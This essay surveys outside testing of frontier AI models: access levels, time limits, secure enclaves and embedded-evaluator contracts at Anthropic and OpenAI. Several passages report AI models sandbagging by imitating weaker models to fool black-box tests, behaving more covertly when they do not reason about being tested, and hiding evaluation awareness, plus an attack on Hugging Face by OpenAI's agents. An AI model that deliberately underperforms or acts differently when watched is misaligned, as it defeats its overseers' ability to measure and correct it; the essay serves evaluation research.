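An outsider who sends questions to an insider gets back answers and perhaps logs. Testers who reach an agreement with the company can ask for more. Charnock and colleagues divide these requests into access to the model, information about it, and time to work on it. A company may grant plenty of one and hardly any of another, so readers learn little from a statement that outsiders "had access" before a release.

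### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Brundage and colleagues call this typical of most current third-party evaluations. It can still include several things that customers don't get:

- A version without refusals. Developers call this a "helpful-only" model, because they have left out or removed the training that makes it decline harmful requests. They can also switch off the safety classifiers. This matters most for tasks that look dangerous, such as the science questions that Claude Fable 5's classifiers often blocked.
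- The raw chain of thought, which can show whether the model declined, gave up early or got stuck.
- Checkpoints, which are snapshots from different points in training. Different snapshots can be best at different things. For many of its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported whichever snapshot scored highest, so an outsider who tested only the final version should expect some lower scores.

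Grey-box access adds the ability to train the model further and some internal signals, such as the probability that the model gives each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who asks 100 times will get an estimate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, but one who can see the probabilities can read off the 30%. Probabilities also reveal rare successes. If the right answer comes up once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it. This method works best for short answers. When a model reasons first, the final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester still needs many runs.

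Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's own examples, can bring out abilities that prompting does not. It gives a better estimate of the most the model could do, although customers who can't fine-tune the model may never see that performance. Grey-box testers may also be able to view some activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers.

White-box access lets testers see and change all of the model's internals. They can suppress one internal signal and check whether the answers change. They can also use gradients, which show how a small change to any internal number would affect the output. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate estimates, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside testers who had tried it on a closed model.

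### One low score, three explanations

Suppose an unreleased model finds the flaw in 60 of 200 faulty programs, a score of 30%. It may be unable to find more. It may be able to find 80% of them but decline many of the tasks because they resemble hacking. Or it may be able to find 80% and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. These invented scores show how more access would separate the explanations:

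| Version tested | Unable | Refusing | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Version without refusals or classifiers | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| The same, fine-tuned on one correct solution | 35% | 80% | 80% |

Reading the raw chain of thought might settle the question sooner, if the model writes there that it is declining or holding back. But a model can hold back without writing that it is doing so.

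The scores in the bottom row are modelled on an experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones, even though its methods included examining the models' internals. The sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat the black-box methods, and changing the prompts didn't reliably help. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

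Those false alarms make it risky to accuse a model of sandbagging. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and a demonstration raises the scores of every sandbagger and of one honest model in five. Out of 100 models, 5 sandbaggers and 19 honest ones would improve, so only about a fifth of those 24 would be sandbaggers.

A tester who only wants to know what the model can do doesn't have to determine its motive. One worked solution can teach a model the format a grader expects, but is unlikely to teach it how to find flaws in 100 more programs. If the model's score rose from 30% to 80% after it saw one solution, that would suggest it already had most of the ability. However, researchers had trained the models in the experiment to sandbag, and a model that learned to sandbag some other way might be harder to catch.

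### What the company can tell testers

Charnock and colleagues sort the useful information into four groups: the training data, the product's set-up, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. Details of the training data help a tester judge contamination. The set-up can change a score even more than contamination can. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. An outsider with full access to the weights could still have badly underestimated the model if they didn't know about that scaffold.

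A company can share its own results without revealing much. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. Such a statement might have alerted METR to a large error in its own work, but it gave METR no way to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests. Testers need the full reports and transcripts to do that.

More access, information or time can partly make up for less of another. A tester with only a few days can use token probabilities to get a precise result from fewer samples. But hundreds of pages of documents are little use to a tester who has no time to read them. Documents also can't replace access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, which would be very hard to find with black-box access even if the tester had the whole training dataset.

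### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with a version without refusals, checkpoints and the raw chain of thought | System prompt, available tools, outline of the training data, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
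| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control of sampling, the classifiers' responses | Settings used in the product, detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All internals, which testers can view and change | Full internal test reports and transcripts, scaffold design, breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

AL1 might suit a minor update, such as a slightly faster version of a model that outsiders tested a few months earlier. AL2 might suit a new model that does far better than the last one, for instance by finishing tasks that take people a week when its predecessor could only finish tasks that take a day. AL3 might suit a model that makes a still larger jump in ability and that the company will release only if the tests show it can't do some dangerous task.

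Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put the raw chain of thought in AL2. Two companies could therefore both claim to offer AL1 and mean different things, so a tester's report should list what the tester received.

Charnock and colleagues also match the levels to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's chairs, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, call it a voluntary tool that companies can use to comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice (matched to AL1), the state of the art (AL2), or something more innovative (AL3).

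The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what the code requires signatory companies to give outside testers. Its examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards. This seems closer to AL3 than to AL1, but a company could argue that the examples are not requirements. A company also doesn't need outside testers if it has already shown that its model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified testers and found none.

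The code also covers the quality of the testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must use elicitation that minimizes both underperformance and deception by the model. Fine-tuning is one of the methods it lists.

### How long testers get

The code says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers have usually had much less. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the public figures with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them:

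| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
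| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Companies often don't disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. The testing of GPT-5 came closest to the code's standard. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, although its evaluation took only three weeks.

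In a week, testers can run tests they already have and find obvious problems. Charnock and colleagues point out that a week is usually too short to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. Suppose a tester has 100 tasks that each take an agent eight hours, wants six attempts at each, and can run 100 agents at once. One full run takes 48 hours. If a fault in the scaffold spoils that run, repeating it brings the total to four days, which fits in a week but not in three days.

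Giving outsiders more time can make their findings less accurate, as well as slow the company's schedule. The model may change a good deal in the four weeks before release, so the version outsiders tested may differ from the one the public gets.

In early 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, decided that it could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in time. It received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, Apollo expected that the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time", and it gave no formal assessment. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on LessWrong, attributes the decision to the model's high evaluation awareness and criticises Anthropic for treating it as a footnote. The two explanations are compatible,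 because when a model recognises the usual tests, testers need new ones, which take time to build. Apollo was right to give no assessment, because readers would have been reassured by a report that it found nothing wrong, even though the test was weak.

### When a model recognises the test

Testers can't rely on a model's written remarks to detect evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 remarked on being tested less often than Opus 4.5 but could often tell tests from real use without saying so in writing.

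Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests can no longer support strong claims about deception. It cites an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed o3's reasoning about being tested from its chain of thought, the rate of covert actions, a sign of deception, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning as it worked, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

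Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, but Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in its activations 6.5% of the time. A tester who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made a broader case in 2024, arguing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits may need white-box access along with documents about how the company built the model. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they try. They may also misidentify why a model gave some answer, because they don't know how the model works.

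These arguments are stronger for deception than for capability. The o3 experiment shows that a model behaves differently when it reasons about being in a test, but it doesn't show that the model solves fewer problems. The sandbagging experiment is the best evidence on capability, and it partly weakens Apollo's case. Apollo expects activations to be harder to disguise than text, but in that experiment a team that could examine the models' internals still could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Fine-tuning worked better at bringing out hidden ability, and it needs only grey-box access.

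Apollo has an interest in deeper access, which would help it do its own work. It proposes that outside testers get whatever the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule is useful even to people who doubt Apollo's other proposals, because nobody would have to agree first on what counts as adequate access in general. Anthropic, for example, suppressed signals of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview during its own tests, so it would have to let outside testers do the same.

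### Why companies limit access

Companies worry most about theft. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that an outsider can use even token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

They describe other risks. A dishonest tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. A tester who works for several companies might accidentally pass one company's methods on to another. Supervising outsiders takes time from staff who may be busy preparing the release. *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outside assessments can't replace internal ones, because a company's own teams know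 its systems best. That is true, but it is also a reason for those teams to share what they know with outsiders.

The LLaMA leak is a good argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against grey-box access, which a company can provide through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. Other industries already use accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each visitor opened, and one staff member who handles outsiders' requests. Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies could offer AL2 today. That seems right for fine-tuning and token probabilities, both of which leading companies have offered before, but white-box access needs stronger protection.

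### Testing inside a sealed chip

A secure enclave is the kind of sealed hardware that could hide a company's weights and a tester's questions from each other. Its chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how such a test works:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
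2. Each side checks the chip's signed report on the software inside, and sends nothing if it isn't the software they agreed on.
3. The company uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the questions and the code that grades the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. If one side wants to hide part of its code, a program checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
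5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases only the results they agreed on.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and to assume that it won't conspire with the owner of the computer.

Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the first use of this method on a company's private model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret prompts. The prompts tested whether the model would produce harmful content, but the same set-up could hold mathematics problems. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the main software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers couldn't see the weights and that Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

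The testers still had to trust Google in several ways. Rewriting Google's code with open software would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect or check all of it. Google's own services signed and verified the report on the enclave's contents, and outsiders can't rebuild every part of the system software to confirm that it matches the published source. A tester who suspected Google of deliberate cheating therefore couldn't have completely ruled it out. The pilot protects better against test questions accidentally ending up in stored logs and later in training data.

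The pilot gave testers the model's answers but not its internals. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested access to internals on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, which were already public. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain read the model's activations inside an enclave with eight chips. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave.

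| Trial | Model | What was secret | What testers could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Nothing, as both the model and the questions were public | Answers |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Not the weights, which were public | Activations |
| AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Weights and prompts | Answers |

Encryption slowed the GLM-5.1 test by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% when a model runs normally in an enclave. The slowdown was larger because the tool that copies activations makes the main processor send the graphics chips many more separate instructions, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings for another model, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds, a run with the tool 1.567 seconds, and a run with the tool and encryption 2.168 seconds. Reading activations in an enclave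 therefore took nearly five times as long as an ordinary run, mostly because of the tool. A tester with 20 business days could probably accept that delay, but one with three might not.

Estimates of the overhead from encryption alone vary widely. Trask and colleagues give less than 5% for their set-up. Phala, another company that sells this technology, measured performance losses of 13–25% on Nvidia's newer B300 chip. It found that the relative overhead grows with faster chips because encrypted data transfer doesn't speed up as much as the calculations do. An earlier prototype, in *Attestable Audits* (2025), ran tests in one of Amazon's enclaves at 2.2 times the cost of running them on an ordinary processor.

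A 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, would give testers a "glass-box" view of a private model. The model would run in an enclave with a standard interface, through which testers could request signals such as activations but never the weights. A separate system would control how much data left the enclave, because a tester who collected enough signals might be able to reconstruct part of the model. The proposal describes the enclave hardware as ready, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface.

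Others are more cautious about the hardware too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations of such systems and versions ready for everyday use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds a similar gap between the secure testing that is possible and what companies have put in place. The trials support this caution, since none has yet given testers the internals of a secret model, and Trask and colleagues still have to extend their method to models that need many machines. They report that negotiating legal agreements and reviewing each other's code slow these tests down most, and that computing cost is no longer the main obstacle.

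## Agreeing terms with the company, and testing without its agreement

Testers who want more access than the public product gives them have to sign a contract with the company, and the contract determines how much of their results can be made public. The public rarely sees these contracts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which require testers to keep the terms of the agreement confidential.

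A year later, the nonprofit research lab Transluce was more open about its agreement with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, sets out the main terms of a six-week pilot inside the company. The pilot examines OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking rather than its capability scores, but a capability tester would have to negotiate the same clauses.

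### Transluce's terms, clause by clause

The first term to agree is the scope of access. From early December, Transluce's staff work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. They can also run some of their own tests. They need OpenAI's approval for anything more.

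A reader needs to know who chose the tests the evaluator saw. If a company has 40 internal tests, 10 of them weak, and the evaluator draws eight at random, the chance of missing every weak one is only about 8%, so a report that finds no weak tests would be reassuring. If the company picks the eight, it could leave out all 10 weak ones. Either report supports conclusions about the tests the evaluator saw, but a random draw would let a reader extend those conclusions to the rest.

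Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing, the devices and the workspace. A fee therefore can't explain a favourable verdict, but Transluce could still lose the fuller assessment that the two organisations intend to carry out after the pilot, in early 2027. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Even on those terms, an assessor who hopes for another contract may soften a report.

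Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening helps protect the company's secrets, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declines. The published terms include no such promise about rejected staff, so a reader can't assume that Transluce got its first choice of team.

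OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report before it comes out. Nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove most of the evidence. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but without the removed evidence, readers could not check the conclusions or that statement.

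Otherwise Transluce has editorial control. This is an improvement on the 2025 contracts, which required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but readers couldn't tell whether it had also removed something embarrassing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. The delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but by the time the report is published, it may describe a model that customers no longer use.

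The tightest restriction covers models that OpenAI hasn't released. Transluce can test at least one, but it can't publish the results. If the released models did well and the internal one did badly, the public report would contain only the good results. A favourable report is therefore no evidence about internal models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version, so someone outside the management will know the internal results. Under the 2025 excerpts, a model stopped counting as non-public once OpenAI released it, so a tester could wait for the release and then ask for approval to publish.

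Transluce's terms contain no clause about what employees tell its staff, but the terms of Apollo Research, another evaluator inside OpenAI, do. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team dropped a test because the model kept failing it. If OpenAI won't attest to this and no document confirms it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong and an attestation puts the company on record. But it also means that readers can't conclude from a report without employee complaints that employees had none.

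Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is an independent oversight body, but it belongs to the foundation's board, and the published terms don't let anyone more independent overrule a refusal. A two-week dispute would take up a third of the pilot.

The most useful clause for readers lets Transluce report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the findings. If Transluce found no serious faults but OpenAI had refused five of its twelve requests, readers could see where faults might remain. The list of requests would still be incomplete, because evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists and may not request one they expect the company to refuse.

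### What the companies promised and what they granted

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, in which Amodei compared the evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he made the promise after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

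Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced embedded assessments with four evaluators.

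| Evaluator | Company | Main subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Employee-like, for six people |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |
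| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |

The OpenAI pilots give evaluators less access than an employee has. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. She argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes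 substantive.

OpenAI defended the pilots as a beginning. It told NPR that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to people who weren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the pilots didn't fulfil Altman's September promise. The announcement mentioned OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but not Altman's stronger promise.

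Anthropic's arrangement looks closer to its pledge, although outsiders have little evidence yet about how it works in practice. METR's published findings from inside the company come mostly from an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October, so more than nine of its eleven weeks had passed before the October announcement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it expected during that assessment, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Employees can be refused access too, but unlike METR, they don't have to assure the public that nothing important was withheld.

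### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed four things to examine: whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect it. Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

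Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, judging the access too limited to assess the claims Apollo had agreed to examine.

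Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later, so it is too early to say OpenAI has broken the agreement. But if Meinke's description is accurate, the current access could address at most part of Apollo's list. Records from one part of one model's training can't show how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. If the scope doesn't change, Apollo's reports will be evidence about that part of training only.

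Apollo had obtained the right to publicly explain the limits of its work, and readers now know about the disagreement months before the final report. Under the confidentiality terms in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, a tester in the same position might have had to keep quiet or withdraw without explaining why.

### The dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made such employees harder to find. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that they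 had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that used to be normal there. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

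Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, the effect on evaluators may be similar, because employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably say less. This makes Apollo's approved list easier to defend, since people on it know they are allowed to talk. But the list doesn't help an employee who isn't on it and has noticed something the approved people missed.

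### What redaction removed from METR's assessment

METR spent eleven weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, holding some fifteen interviews and examining data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so the assessment relies on company records and employees' accounts.

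Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of their evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
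| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only the public figures could therefore defend almost any answer between "hardly faster" and "nearly three times as fast". METR settled on about twice as fast, partly because of evidence that it couldn't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that the details "could accelerate other AI developers".

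Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a plausible reason for hiding a training method, but outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it covers. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

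Redaction does less damage when the evaluator controls the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator sees ten pieces of evidence, six of which point to a large speed-up and four to a small one, and the company redacts the six. Readers who weighed only the remaining four would conclude that the speed-up was small. If the evaluator can publish its own conclusion, based on all ten, and say that the missing evidence mattered, readers at least learn which way the full set pointed, though they can't check whether the evaluator weighed it well.

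METR's other report suggests that Anthropic didn't use its redaction rights to suppress unwelcome conclusions. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which added that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded 2. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was literally true of that indicator, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This criticism appeared even though Anthropic could redact that document too.

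The assessment also shows what outsiders miss when they test only public models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public scores could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, with no lasting change in the speed of progress. Scores from later internal models made a lasting change seem more likely. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could date progress that never appeared in a public launch.

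Interviews and polls were weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight. The estimate also doesn't measure how fast models improve, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the computing.

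### Is METR independent?

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the company can't penalize people for writing an honest but unfavorable report, or keep that report from the public. The company could do this through money, control over staff and their future jobs, friendships, or power over publication. Anthropic uses a narrower definition, which rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally, but doesn't clearly rule out having friends who work there.

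SE Gyges flatly answers no to the title question about METR. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which SE Gyges argues are worth money because tokens are what the companies sell. This objection is weak for the November assessment, because METR used most of the tokens to analyse Anthropic's own data. Those tokens were part of the cost of the inspection, like the desks OpenAI provides for Transluce. Free tokens for METR's other research would be closer to income, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

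METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving's money was meant for METR from the start but admits to having no proof. Even if it wasn't, METR's funding isn't fully separate from people who gain when Anthropic does well, though it is much further removed than a fee from Anthropic would be.

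The best evidence on social ties comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably require an auditor with such ties to step aside, and proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. Such a review would be a good idea even if METR's reports are entirely fair, because readers of a heavily redacted report have to judge it largely by who wrote it.

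SE Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company with thousands. The November assessment supports this. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, about half a year of work for one person, and it covered a single question. A small team can be just as independent, but it has to rely more on the company to point it to the right records.

METR's strongest point is its power to publish. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it reported that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold earlier than the company had said. SE Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two November reports, which count against the idea that METR would avoid embarrassing Anthropic. But one embarrassing result doesn't show what METR would do if it risked losing access to the company by publishing a worse one.

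SE Gyges's comparison with banking is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. Amodei's analogy therefore holds much better for what embedded evaluators may see than for what they can enforce. METR can publish what it finds, which is a meaningful check on Anthropic's claims, but it can't make the company act on its findings.

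### Accenture and Goodfire

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code.

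Accenture is a customer of Anthropic and helps other businesses use AI, so it isn't a third party in NIST's sense. A report that Claude was worse than Anthropic claimed could embarrass Accenture's consultants, who may have recommended Claude to clients. But Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, and it can supply far more staff than METR. Its experience with customers could also make it good at judging whether a model can do real office work. Readers could treat its results as a well-informed customer's report, provided Accenture publishes the tasks and the failures.

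Goodfire's position at OpenAI is similar in some ways. It studies the internals of models there, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But work intended mainly to help a company improve its models should reassure outsiders less than work intended to check the company's claims.

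People who move between evaluators and companies can create another conflict of interest, because evaluators may be reluctant to offend a future employer. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address job moves but do little about friendships.

### AEF-1 and pooled funding

Readers can compare agreements only if evaluators describe them the same way. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for this, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked.

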